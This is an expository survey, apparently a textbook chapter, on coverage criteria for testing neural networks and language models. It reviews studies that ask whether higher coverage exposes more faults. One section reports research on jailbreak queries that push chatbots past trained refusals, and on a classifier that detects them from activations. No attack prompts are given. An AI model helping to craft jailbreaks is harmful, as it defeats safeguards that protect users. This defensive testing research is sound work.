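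ADEPT stores intermediate results such as activation traces and mutants, so testers can score a second test set without recomputing them. Its reports list the score, the main settings, and the time spent on preparation and scoring. For measures that use the network, it accepts only models built with Keras, one of several common programming libraries. For input distribution coverage, users must supply a trained VAE. If they don't name a layer for surprise adequacy, the tool picks one, which is convenient but risky because the choice of layer can matter a lot. ADEPT calculates the mutation score by dividing the number of killed mutants by the number generated, so any mutants that no test can kill will keep the score below 100%.

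Kao and colleagues say that practitioners find adequacy tools hard to use, citing *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an interview study of 22 developers. That paper's own summary of the interviews highlights other difficulties: updates that break what used to work, differences between results in development and in live use, and the collection of test data. Easier software alone would not solve these problems, but they are a good guide to which measure is worth the effort.

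For a team collecting data, input distribution coverage seems the most useful, because the decoder can show what is missing and the figure doesn't change with every new version of the network. Byun and colleagues also found their related measure better than the activation-based ones for building a balanced test set. If the team already has a large unlabelled pool, it can choose inputs to label from across the whole range of surprise scores. A rise in these scores after release suggests that the incoming data have changed from those used in development.

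Mutation is more suitable once the tests have labels and the team wants to know whether they would catch a faulty update. Mutants that need no retraining are a sensible start, and a team with a small network can add some retrained mutants that imitate mistakes the team has made. The surviving mutants are often more informative than the score. For instance, if the tests can't detect a mutant trained without night photographs, the team knows to add night photographs to the tests.

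Whichever measure a team chooses, it should fix the measure's settings before comparing test sets and record them with the score. It shouldn't borrow a target such as 80% from another project. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that the relationship between these scores and the faults detected varies widely between networks, so the same score can reflect thorough testing of one network and poor testing of another.

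## Checking whether higher coverage finds more faults

Testers who raise coverage usually hope that a test set with higher coverage will expose more faults than another of the same size. If so, coverage measures the quality of a test set. Some researchers go further and treat coverage as a goal for software that generates tests, or as a sign that a network is *robust*, meaning hard to fool by slightly altering its inputs. Each of these claims needs its own experiment, because evidence for one does little to support the others.

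### How to run the check

To check whether higher coverage finds more faults in a particular network, a tester needs a large pool of labelled inputs. The tester draws many test sets of the same size from the pool, measures each set's coverage, counts the faults it exposes, and calculates the correlation between coverage and the number of faults.

A common choice is *Spearman's rank correlation*, which uses only the order of the test sets. The tester ranks the sets by coverage and then by faults. If d is the difference between a set's two ranks, n is the number of sets, and there are no ties, then

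correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

The result is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Suppose five test sets of 100 images give these results:

| Test set | Coverage | Faults exposed | Rank by coverage | Rank by faults | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 43% | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 44% | 9 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
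| D | 46% | 7 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 49% | 8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8, so the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

Five test sets are too few to rule out luck. With 60 sets, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with 500 sets, about 0.09. A significant correlation can therefore be too weak to be useful. If the correlation is 0.3, the set with higher coverage in a random pair will find more faults about 60% of the time. At 0.7, that rises to about 75%.

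### Why the test sets must be the same size

Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and to expose more faults. Suppose a network has ten faults, each of which affects a random 1% of inputs. A random test set of 100 inputs will expose six of them on average, and a set of 500 will expose nearly all ten. The larger set will usually have higher coverage too, because every extra input has some chance of activating something new. A tester who mixes sets of different sizes will therefore see a correlation between coverage and faults found, even if coverage adds no information beyond the number of inputs.

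Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, found this problem in the early evidence for coverage. The researchers who proposed DeepGauge's criteria and surprise adequacy had added adversarial examples to an ordinary test set and observed that coverage rose. The rise in surprise coverage described in the previous section, for example, came with 5,000 additional images. Chen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a control. They measured the k-multisection coverage of 5,000 ordinary images on ResNet-20, a network that classifies the small CIFAR-10 photographs, and then added 5,000 more images of either kind:

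| Test set | Coverage |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary images | 58.53% |
| The same, plus 5,000 adversarial examples | 63.83% |
| The same, plus 5,000 other ordinary images | 64.50% |

The ordinary images raised coverage slightly more than the adversarial examples did. Adding adversarial examples may therefore raise coverage only because it increases the number of images.

### Counting faults instead of wrong outputs

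Developers can eventually trace a program's failure to a faulty line, but testers of a neural network see only wrong outputs, and a single fault can cause many of them. Suppose one test set contains 20 pictures of red-nosed clowns that the network mistakes for cars, and another contains eight pictures that it gets wrong for eight different reasons. The first set produces more wrong outputs, but the team learns much more about what to fix from the second.

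Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, estimate the number of faults by grouping similar errors:

1. They run the network on its training and test data and collect the images that it misclassifies.
2. They describe each of these images by 512 features from VGG-16, a separate image network, together with the correct class and the class that the network chose.
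3. They compress these descriptions and use a clustering program to find groups of similar ones. Each group counts as one fault, and they discard images that belong to no group.

A test set exposes a fault if it contains at least one image from that fault's group. The program found 85 groups among the 9,270 images that one digit network misclassified.

To check that the groups reflect real causes, Aghababaeyan and colleagues retrained two networks, each time adding 85% of one group to the training data. On average, the retrained networks correctly classified 67% and 69% of the images held back from that group, but only 28% and 30% of the images in other groups. Arbitrary groups would not have produced such a difference. The count is still an approximation, because the check covered only the ten largest groups for each network and the improvement on other groups suggests that some groups share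 a cause.

The way researchers count faults can change their results. In preliminary experiments, Aghababaeyan and colleagues counted individual wrong outputs and found no significant correlation with either coverage or the variety of the images. When they counted groups of wrong outputs instead, they found a significant correlation with variety.

Many other studies use adversarial examples, which researchers can produce in large numbers without new labels, because a small alteration should leave the right answer unchanged. But the result depends on how they alter the images. For ResNet-20, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between strong activation coverage and the share of adversarial examples when they used the *fast gradient sign method*, which changes all the pixels in one step. With three methods that try to keep the changes small, the correlation was between 0.06 and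 0.14. They attribute the difference to larger changes, which more easily push neurons above their activation range. If they are right, coverage was mainly measuring how heavily they had altered the images.

This weakens the early evidence for coverage, but defenders of coverage can use the same argument. If adversarial examples represent natural faults poorly, a measure that fails to track adversarial examples might still track the errors a network makes on ordinary inputs. Experiments on unaltered images are therefore the more important test.

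### Coverage as a measure of a test set

Chen and colleagues compared seven criteria on nine network-dataset pairs, which took more than six months of computing. The tasks were recognising digits, photographs and spoken words, and steering a car. For each pair and each method of altering inputs, they made 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs), mixing ordinary and adversarial inputs in random proportions. If coverage responds to adversarial inputs, sets with more of them should have higher coverage.

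Higher coverage on the structural criteria rarely meant that more faults were found. Among 29 pairings of a network with a type of alteration, k-multisection coverage had a positive correlation of at least 0.4 in only one pairing and a negative correlation in 13. Strong activation coverage did best, with a correlation of at least 0.4 in five pairings and a negative correlation in three.

The correlations were especially erratic for the two driving networks, Dave and Chauffeur. For Dave, the correlation for neuron coverage was 0.19 when the altered images had patches over part of the view and −0.86 when they had different lighting. For Chauffeur, two criteria ranked the same sets of patched images in nearly opposite orders, with correlations of 0.81 for strong activation coverage and −0.99 for k-multisection coverage.

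Likelihood-based surprise coverage looked much better. It correlated at least moderately with the share of adversarial examples for five of the nine combinations, and the correlation reached 0.99 for both driving networks. However, these results depended on the upper bound for surprise scores, which Chen and colleagues had set at the highest score in the test data. When they lowered the bound to exclude the top tenth of scores, the correlation fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 for the digit network, and from between 0.54 and 0.71 to about −0.85 for ResNet-20. This is probably because many adversarial examples scored above the new bound and no longer counted. Testers have no rule for choosing this bound, so they can't tell in advance which result they will get.

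The correlation almost disappeared when the test sets contained only ordinary inputs. Chen and colleagues calculated 61 correlations between coverage and the share of wrong outputs in sets of 1,000 inputs. None reached 0.4. Thirteen were weak but positive, three were negative, and the other 45 were not significant. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) also found no strong correlation between coverage and the number of natural inputs a network misclassified.

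Chen and colleagues suggest that natural errors are too rare for error counts to differ much between test sets. The digit network, for instance, misclassifies about 13 of every 1,000 images, and that number varies by chance by about four either way. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because two of their networks misclassify about a third of ImageNet photographs, and even there no correlation exceeded 0.19. But random sets of 1,000 images tend to have similar coverage and error counts, so the experiment can't show what would happen with test sets that differ as much as carefully and carelessly built ones.

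Aghababaeyan and colleagues used only ordinary images and counted groups of errors. They drew 60 test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images, for six combinations of a network and a dataset. This gave 30 correlations for each measure. They included two measures of variety that use only the images' features and ignore the tested network:

| Measure | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
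|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| Standard deviation of image features | 10 |
| K-multisection coverage | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| Neuron coverage | 2 |
| Boundary coverage | 2 |
| Strong activation coverage | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Across the seven coverage criteria, 18 of 210 correlations were significant and positive. If coverage were unrelated to faults, chance would produce about five. The results may reflect a weak relationship, but no criterion showed it consistently.

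*Geometric diversity* is the squared volume that the images' feature vectors span. If each row of a table V holds the features of one image, it is

diversity = determinant of (V × Vᵀ)

where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped. Two images with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a diversity of 1. Two more similar images, with (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1), have a diversity of only 0.01. In the dispute over NLC, researchers disagreed about whether more diverse test sets should have higher coverage. With the older criteria they mostly don't. Only 13 of 175 correlations between geometric diversity and coverage were positive and significant.

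The perfect score of 30 out of 30 exaggerates the advantage of diversity. For four of the six combinations, diversity's correlations with faults were between 0.25 and 0.39, barely enough to be significant with 60 test sets. On LeNet-4, which classifies pictures of clothes, they were between 0.26 and 0.32, and all five were significant. K-multisection coverage had correlations between 0.18 and 0.36 on the same network, but only two were significant. The gap was much clearer on LeNet-5, which classifies digits. Diversity had correlations of 0.26 to 0.37 there, while those for k-multisection coverage ranged from −0.13 to 0.19.

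The design may also favour diversity, because both the diversity score and the groups of errors rely on features from VGG-16. Aghababaeyan and colleagues checked for this bias by grouping all the test images, including those the network got right. Test sets that contained more of these groups did not expose significantly more faults. This makes the bias less likely, but repeating the experiment with features from a different network would be more convincing.

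Neither experiment provides much evidence on sign-sign coverage, which measures the effect of one neuron on another. Chen and colleagues left it out of their main experiment because it takes so long to compute, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues couldn't get the software to work on most of their networks. For the criteria they did test, if a tester already knows the size of a set of ordinary images, its coverage score helps very little in predicting how many faults the set will expose.

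### Coverage as a goal for generating tests

Coverage could still help a program that creates new inputs. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this on four networks that read digits, two that classify photographs and two that steer a car. They started with sets of 100 images split equally among the classes, and altered the images with two standard methods for making adversarial examples. They added to both methods a term that rewards more even activation within a layer, which tends to activate previously inactive neurons. They varied the weight of this term from 0 to 100,000 and produced 2,095 test sets.

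They then calculated how coverage correlated with three properties that a good test set should have. This gave 64 results for each property, and they called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7.

| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlations | Negative correlations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of images that fool the network | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Naturalness of the images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
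| Even spread of the network's answers over the classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The correlations reported by Harel-Canada and colleagues show no consistent relationship between coverage and successful attacks. This is a milder conclusion than their own, which is that raising coverage is likely to harm the detection of defects. Of their results, 33 were negative, 23 were positive, and the remaining eight had no value. Only one negative correlation was strong, and some were as weak as −0.04. The two strong positive correlations both came from one digit network under one attack, at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. At thresholds above zero, the average correlation was between −0.08 and 0.09.

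The weight of the added term had a clearer effect. As it rose from 0 to 100,000, the average share of images that fooled the network fell from 65% to 35%. A search with two goals often does worse on each, so the drop may be due as much to dividing the effort as to coverage. DeepXplore's coverage goal had a similar effect on digits.

Harel-Canada and colleagues found that, for photographs and road scenes, higher coverage usually went with less natural images. They scored naturalness with two standard measures from research on computer-generated images. One uses a separate image network to assess whether the images are recognisable and varied, and the other measures how much their features differ from those of the originals. The researchers left out the digit images, for which these measures are unsuitable.

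For the spread of answers, they used *Pielou's evenness*, which ecologists use to describe how evenly a population divides into species. If p is the share of the test set that the network assigns to a class, then

evenness = −(sum of p × log p over all classes) / log(number of classes)

The value is 1 if the network predicts all ten digits equally often and 0 if it gives the same answer every time. If it classifies half the images as eights and divides the rest evenly among the other digits, the value is 0.78. Some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for higher coverage tends to push images towards those classes.

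Harel-Canada and colleagues say they do not consider neuron coverage useless, but they warn against making it the objective of test generation. Their experiment used only adversarial alterations, so the argument that such alterations are poor stand-ins for natural faults applies to it too.

In 2020, Yan and colleagues compared adversarial methods with DeepHunter, a tool that changes images at random, for example by rotating, blurring or brightening them, and uses coverage to decide which ones to keep. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Yang, Shi and colleagues repeated that study with an additional dataset of satellite images and a larger network. They confirmed that methods that follow the gradient, as DeepXplore does, expose significantly more wrong outputs than DeepHunter. Suspecting that rotation and blurring, which gradient methods can't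 use, might be making DeepHunter less effective, they compared a version restricted to those changes with one restricted to changes in pixel values. The first did about as well as the second.

Yang and colleagues also isolated the contribution of coverage, which the other experiments did not. They divided altered images that the network misclassified into those that raised coverage and those that did not, then retrained networks on one group or the other. If coverage identifies more useful tests, the first group should produce better networks. They found no significant difference on 11 measures of how well the networks withstood adversarial examples. The p-values, which show how easily chance could produce a difference of the observed size, ranged from 0.079 to 0.487, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. But it gives no reason to discard a failing test because it adds no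 coverage.

One result favours tools like DeepHunter. When Yang and colleagues retrained networks on adversarial examples from gradient methods, the networks' accuracy on DeepHunter's images fell. The tool therefore finds failures that this kind of training doesn't fix, even if it finds fewer of them. A team could reasonably use both kinds of tests. But DeepHunter's image changes, rather than coverage, may explain why it finds these failures. We can't tell from this comparison, because none of its five methods applied those changes without using coverage to select among the results.

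### Coverage as a sign of a robust network

In *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Dong, Liu and colleagues compared coverage and robustness across 100 networks. They trained 25 networks on digits or photographs, then produced the other 75 by retraining each network separately on adversarial examples from three attack methods. The work took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

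They measured robustness in two ways. The *Lipschitz constant* limits how much a network's output can change when its input changes. For a fully connected layer, they add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and use the largest total. The first hidden layer of the small network from the first section computes 4x₁ + x₂, −2x₂ and x₂ − x₁, so the totals are 5, 2 and 2, and the constant is 5. If neither input changes by more than 0.1, no neuron in this layer can change by more than 0.5. In simple networks, multiplying the layers' constants gives a limit for the whole network, and a lower limit means a more robust network. The *CLEVER score* estimates how much a particular input can change before the network's answer could change, so a higher score is better.

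Dong and colleagues ran the same test set through every network trained on the same data. Neuron coverage did not correlate significantly with the Lipschitz constant, and it had a weak negative correlation with CLEVER robustness scores, between −0.16 and −0.29. Strong activation coverage was the only criterion that correlated positively with robustness, and it did so weakly and only on photographs.

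This is unsurprising because a network in which most neurons are active for most inputs will get high neuron coverage from almost any test set. That coverage reflects the network's design and doesn't measure whether small changes to an input can alter the network's answer. Coverage is also meant for comparing test sets, not networks.

Dong and colleagues found no support for the more plausible claim that retraining on tests that raise coverage makes a network more robust. For every criterion, they found no positive correlation between the rise in coverage from adding adversarial examples to the test set and the change in robustness after retraining. For photographs, top-k coverage correlated negatively with the CLEVER robustness scores. However, they did not hold the number of added examples fixed, and the attacks succeeded far more often on some networks than on others, so differences in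 that number may have obscured a relationship.

Yang and colleagues retrained networks on a series of datasets with increasing coverage and found that none of their quality measures improved at every step. Such steady improvement is a demanding standard, because random variation in training can interrupt a real trend. Still, neither study offers evidence that coverage predicts robustness. Dong and colleagues point out that a programmer can fix a fault in ordinary software and leave the rest of the program alone, whereas retraining can change all of a network's weights. The result is almost a new network, which may have new faults.

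### The same dispute over code coverage

Software engineers had a similar argument earlier about ordinary code. In 2014, Inozemtseva and Holmes reported that a test suite's code coverage is not strongly correlated with how well it detects faults. Harel-Canada and colleagues present their result as a parallel finding for neural networks. Engineers still use code coverage, but their reasons for doing so apply only partly to networks.

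The best reason to measure code coverage is that tests can't reveal a fault in a line they never execute, such as the wrong sign in the landing program. This is true however weak the correlation between coverage and faults found. Neuron coverage has no such guarantee, because a network's errors usually come from many weights acting together. A tester can't conclude that an inactive neuron contains a fault the tests have missed, and one correct answer from an active neuron is little evidence that the next will be correct. Aghababaeyan and colleagues note that testers of ordinary code assume that inputs which run the same part of a program tend to pass or fail together, and that this assumption doesn't hold for neural networks. A weak correlation is therefore more damaging to the case for neuron coverage than to the case for code coverage.

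Comparing test sets of equal size leaves out one benefit of measuring coverage, which is that programmers who see an unexecuted branch write another test for it. But those extra tests cost money, and the team could have spent the same amount on random tests. The useful comparison is between tests added to raise coverage and an equal number added for another reason. Yang and colleagues' two groups of failing images come closest to that comparison for neural networks, and coverage made no significant difference there.

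Finally, coverage may still help testers find gaps in a test set, even if the correlation is weak. An inactive neuron might point to a missing test, as the unexecuted line did in the landing program. For a neuron that the test set never activates, a tester could look for training images that strongly activate it and discover that they all show snow. Harel-Canada and colleagues' warning about coverage as an objective does not exclude this use. Researchers could test it directly by giving one group of testers a list of inactive neurons with such images, giving another group only the test set, and counting the missing conditions that each group finds.

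## Applying coverage to language models

A digit classifier takes one image and picks one of ten answers, whereas a language model takes a text of any length and usually produces another text. Testers can still measure a language model's coverage by recording activations, but they first have to decide which ones to record and at which point in the text.

### What to count

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer splits a text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which updates each token's list using information from other tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each list separately.

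Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo*, count four groups of outputs in each block as neurons. Two come from the attention layer, before and after its last set of weights, and two come from the feed-forward layer, which consists of two fully connected layers. They leave out the intermediate values used to compute how strongly one token draws on another. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models*, count only the final output of each attention layer and each feed-forward layer.

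The choice of what counts as a neuron matters as much here as it did for convolutional layers. Llama-2-7B has 32 blocks, and each token's list holds 4,096 numbers, or 11,008 inside the feed-forward layer. The broader definition gives 3 × 4,096 + 11,008 = 23,296 neurons per block and 745,472 in total, compared with a total of 262,144 under the narrower one. Both totals are far below the model's 7 billion parameters, because most parameters are weights and each neuron has thousands of them.

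A neuron in a transformer also produces a separate output for every token, so testers need a rule for combining them. Ren and colleagues take the average, which can hide a strong but brief response, especially in long texts. A neuron that outputs 1 for one token and 0 for the rest averages 0.05 over 20 tokens and 0.005 over 200. Taking the maximum favors long texts, because they give every neuron more chances to pass the threshold. Zhou and colleagues use the activations at the last token of the query. In models that write text, the activations at each token can depend only on that token and earlier ones, so only the last token's activations can reflect the whole query.

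Some criteria require too much memory or computation at this scale. For Llama-2-7B under the broader definition, plain neuron coverage needs 745,472 yes-or-no entries. NLC, the variance-based measure, needs about 5.5 billion numbers for its covariance matrices, or 22 gigabytes at four bytes each. By Ren and colleagues' formula, sign-sign coverage of 5,000 texts would take on the order of 10¹⁹ steps.

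Zhou and colleagues rule out criteria based on activation ranges because finding the ranges would mean running all the training data through the model. Ren and colleagues can use these criteria because they train each model further for one task, and the training sets for these tasks hold between 25,000 and 4.5 million texts. The resulting ranges reflect the model's behaviour on that task, but give little information about its behaviour on the much larger body of text it learned from earlier.

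### Coverage and errors in six language models

Ren and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, GPT-2, Llama and T5 on six tasks. Four were classification tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether a review is positive, deciding whether two questions mean the same, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The other two were translation and summarising. They used seven criteria: neuron coverage, k-multisection coverage, boundary coverage, strong activation coverage, two versions of NLC, and *causal coverage*, the share of connections between neurons for which the tests give statistical evidence that one neuron affects the other. Neuron coverage had three thresholds and k-multisection coverage had three numbers of sections, which makes 11 settings in total. The main classification results cover these settings for three models, or three types of model, giving 33 configurations.

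They first asked whether coverage responds to errors. They began with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and added 5,000 altered copies that it got wrong. Coverage rose under nearly every criterion except the original NLC. They then repeated the measurement with 5,000 copies that had similar small changes, such as "Htow" for "How", but that the model still got right. For the models that only generate text, GPT-2 and Llama, coverage rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

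| Criterion | Adding noisy texts | Adding erroneous texts |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 100-section coverage | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary coverage | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Strong activation coverage | 21.8 | 22.6 |

Erroneous texts added only 0.32% more coverage than noisy ones, according to the paper's summary. Its results section also gives 0.28%, and the rounded values in its table average 0.23 percentage points. Whichever figure is right, the noisy texts alone account for about 95% of the rise. The rest does not seem to be pure chance, since 16 of the 26 differences the researchers could test were statistically significant, but it is too small to be of much use to a tester. Chen and colleagues' control with ordinary photographs had led to the same conclusion for image networks.

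Coverage did better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the 5,000 original texts with an equally large set of near-copies of a few of them, and with a larger set of near-copies. They expected the originals to score highest and the smaller set of near-copies lowest. The scores fell in this order in 26 of the 33 classification configurations and in 18 of the 22 for translation and summarising. Chance alone would produce this order one time in six.

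Comparing the originals with the larger set of copies is more informative, because a measure that only rewarded size would score the copies higher. The originals scored higher in 30 of the 33 classification configurations, and two of the three exceptions were ties on BERT, where coverage was already at or near 100%. Yuan and colleagues reported much worse results for images, where most of the older criteria gave the larger set of noisy copies a higher score.

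The test of category balance compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split evenly between two. Coverage rose in that order in 30 of 33 configurations. On BERT, with a threshold of 0.75, it rose from 59.0% to 67.5% and then to 83.0%, so adding a second category raised coverage more than doubling the number of texts did. This is an easy test, because a set with one category is about as unbalanced as possible. Coverage would be more useful for unlabelled texts, since testers can check the balance of labelled texts by counting the labels.

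### Does coverage help to generate failing texts?

The last experiment used coverage to guide a search for errors. Ren and colleagues started from 1,000 texts and produced 10,000 new ones by replacing words with synonyms, changing tenses and repeating words. The coverage-guided searches kept any new text that raised coverage and altered it further.

| Method | Texts that changed the model's answer, out of 10,000 |
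|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Guided by boundary coverage | 1,815 |
| Guided by strong activation coverage | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

The paper describes the gain as 4.56% in some places and 3.35% in another. The results support the first figure, since 20.45% − 15.89% = 4.56 percentage points, and no comparison in the table gives 3.35. In relative terms, the combined method found 29% more failures. Neuron coverage alone found 15 more failures, a difference that chance could easily explain.

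It isn't clear that coverage caused the larger gains. As the paper describes it, the random method altered the original texts, while the guided methods could alter a text that they had already altered. Using three criteria also gives a text three ways to qualify for further alteration. The guided texts may therefore have caused more failures because they differed more from the originals, and some may have changed in meaning, in which case a different answer would be correct. A fairer control would alter randomly chosen texts the same number of times. Guidance by all three criteria took about 265 seconds, but the paper gives no time for the random method, so we can't tell how many more failures the random method would have found in the same time.

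Ren and colleagues report similar patterns in models ranging from BERT (110 million parameters) to Llama (7 billion). But these models date from 2018 to 2023, and the classification tasks had only two to four possible answers. The models are also small compared with the systems of 2026, which hold long conversations, write programs and carry out multi-step tasks. The results are therefore a reasonable guide to text classifiers but a much weaker guide to these newer systems. Outside testers often can't repeat the measurements on the strongest models because the developers don't release the activations.

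### Ordinary queries and jailbreaks

Zhou and colleagues studied chatbots' failures instead of wrong classifications. A *jailbreak* is a query that someone has worded to make a model give an answer it was trained to refuse. They set three requirements for a coverage criterion:

- Rewording queries that are already in the test set should add little coverage.
- Jailbreak queries should add a lot.
- The criterion should behave similarly on different models.

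They measured the coverage of 1,500 ordinary queries on four models with between 125 million and 27 billion parameters. They then added 500 queries of one kind at a time. The table gives the average relative increase in the attention layers:

| Criterion | Reworded ordinary queries | Jailbreak queries |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | 3.2% | 15.2% |
| Top-10 coverage | 7.5% | 17.4% |
| Top-1 patterns | 33.0% | 33.0% |
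| Clusters of similar activations | 24.1% | 45.9% |
| NLC | 2.8% | 44.0% |

The third criterion records which neuron is most active in each layer and counts the distinct patterns. Almost every query produced a new pattern, so adding 500 queries to 1,500 raised the score by a third whatever the queries were. NLC separated the two kinds of query well on average, but its increase for jailbreaks ranged from 5% on one model to 109% on another. Zhou and colleagues therefore prefer plain neuron coverage and top-10 coverage. But they chose a separate threshold for each model, from 0.1 to 50, so the coverage figures are not comparable between models.

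Replacing 500 ordinary queries with jailbreaks, which keeps the size of the test set fixed, still raised neuron coverage in the attention layers by an average of 10.7%, but slightly lowered it in the feed-forward layers. Jailbreaks and reworded queries differed most clearly in the middle blocks. In the three larger models, the difference shrank as the model generated its answer, so measuring at the last token of the query worked best and didn't require generating a reply.

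This experiment lacks the control that Ren and colleagues used. Jailbreak queries often have unusual wording, and an equally unusual but harmless query might raise coverage just as much. Two of the four models had received no safety training, so they had no trained refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. Yet one of them, Pythia-12B, showed the largest rise in neuron coverage, at 24%. This suggests that coverage rose at least partly because the text was unusual, and not only because it caused a failure.

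Zhou and colleagues also trained a small classifier to recognise jailbreaks from the number of active neurons in each block. It averaged about 94% accuracy over three models and six sets of queries. Depending on the model, it wrongly flagged between 5% and 18% of a set of ordinary questions from a source not used in training. Such a classifier may be useful for detecting jailbreaks, but it classifies single queries and doesn't show whether a test set is adequate.

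### Counting features instead of neurons

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of inactive neurons gives a tester little idea of which tests to write. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to provide more meaningful units. It is a separate small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, from which it can approximately rebuild the original activations. The numbers in the longer list are *features*. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, describe a common version. If x is the list of activations and W is a table of weights, then

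features z = ReLU(xW)

rebuilt activations x̂ = zWᵀ

training error = (squared distance between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the features)

The second part of the training error pushes most features to zero, and λ sets how strongly. To find out what a feature responds to, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and usually have another language model write a short description. One feature in the paper responds to questions about cheating in exams.

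A large reference collection shows which features can occur in the task, and a language model picks out the relevant ones. Coverage is the share of the relevant features that the smaller dataset also activates. If the reference collection activates 200 relevant features and the smaller dataset activates 150 of them, coverage is 75%, and the tester gets descriptions of the 50 missing features.

Li, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between the feature coverage of a model's training data and how well the model learned to detect toxic messages. A model may well learn more from examples of more kinds of message, but the correlation doesn't show that a test set with higher feature coverage exposes more faults.

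Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, apply features to test sets directly. They average each feature's activation over the tokens of a question and add up the averages over the benchmark. They then divide by the mean total for all features:

coverage of a feature = its total activation / mean total activation of all features

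For instance, if four features have total activations of 6, 1, 1 and 0 on a benchmark, dividing by the mean of 2 gives scores of 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The fourth feature is missing from the benchmark, and the first is activated three times as much as the average.

They used the features of Llama 3.1 8B to measure ten common benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. A few features dominated, including one for discussions of English Premier League football. A feature for keeping professional boundaries when a user asks for roleplay was among the least covered, and 314 features were missing from the benchmarks altogether. The roleplay gap is of practical use to a company that offers a chatbot to the public, because someone can write tests to fill it.

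The same method can break accuracy down by feature. Each question counts towards the model's score for a feature in proportion to how strongly it activates that feature. If a feature's activation is 3 on a question the model answers correctly and 1 on a question it answers wrongly, the model's score for that feature is 3/(3 + 1) = 75%.

A target of 100% would make little sense here, because a language model judged at most 34.5% of the Llama features to be relevant to any one of the ten benchmarks. The method also can't reveal a gap for a concept that the autoencoder never learned, a weakness it shares with input distribution coverage.

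### Whether features are reliable units

Two autoencoders trained on the same model may find different gaps in coverage. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values learned substantially different features. It also compares autoencoders trained on less data with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data often reconstructed the activations nearly as well, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features are stable. Other research cited in the paper suggests that the unstable features carry little information, which would make the problem less serious for the main features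 than for the rare ones that matter to a tester looking for gaps.

A feature can also stay inactive when its subject is present. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, showed a language model texts that activate a feature, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether these activated the feature too. Of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts. People compared samples of the new texts with the originals, and found 79% of those that had failed to activate the feature indistinguishable in kind, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. The failures therefore seem to come from the features, not the new texts. The 82 features are only about 6% of those tested, but Tian and colleagues had already excluded nearly four-fifths of the features they sampled, because these were too rare or did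 not respond reliably to shortened texts. Features from larger autoencoders, which are more detailed, responded less reliably to similar texts on average.

Researchers often accept a learned feature as genuine if its direction closely matches the true one. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested this practice in a toy network small enough for the true features to be known. Bal removed each matched feature and checked whether the network's output changed. In a badly trained autoencoder, 17 of 22 matched features never became active when the true feature was present, so removing them had no effect. In a well-trained one, 2 of 22 failed in this way. On GPT-2 small, a real language model, 1 of 7 did, but seven features are too few to estimate a rate.

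If a feature doesn't activate on the subject its description names, tests about that subject can't cover it, and a tester who trusts the description will keep adding tests for a gap that doesn't exist. Before adding tests for a feature that the test set doesn't activate, testers should write a few texts about its subject and check that those texts activate it. They can also look for the subject in the test set by searching for keywords or reading the tests.

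### Coverage of written requirements

All of these measures are based on the model's internals. *Prompt coverage* is instead based on written requirements, whose absence made neuron coverage hard to interpret. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) introduces it for programs that a language model writes from a description, or prompt. It is the share of the requirements in the prompt that at least one test checks, so it evaluates tests of the generated program, not tests of the language model.

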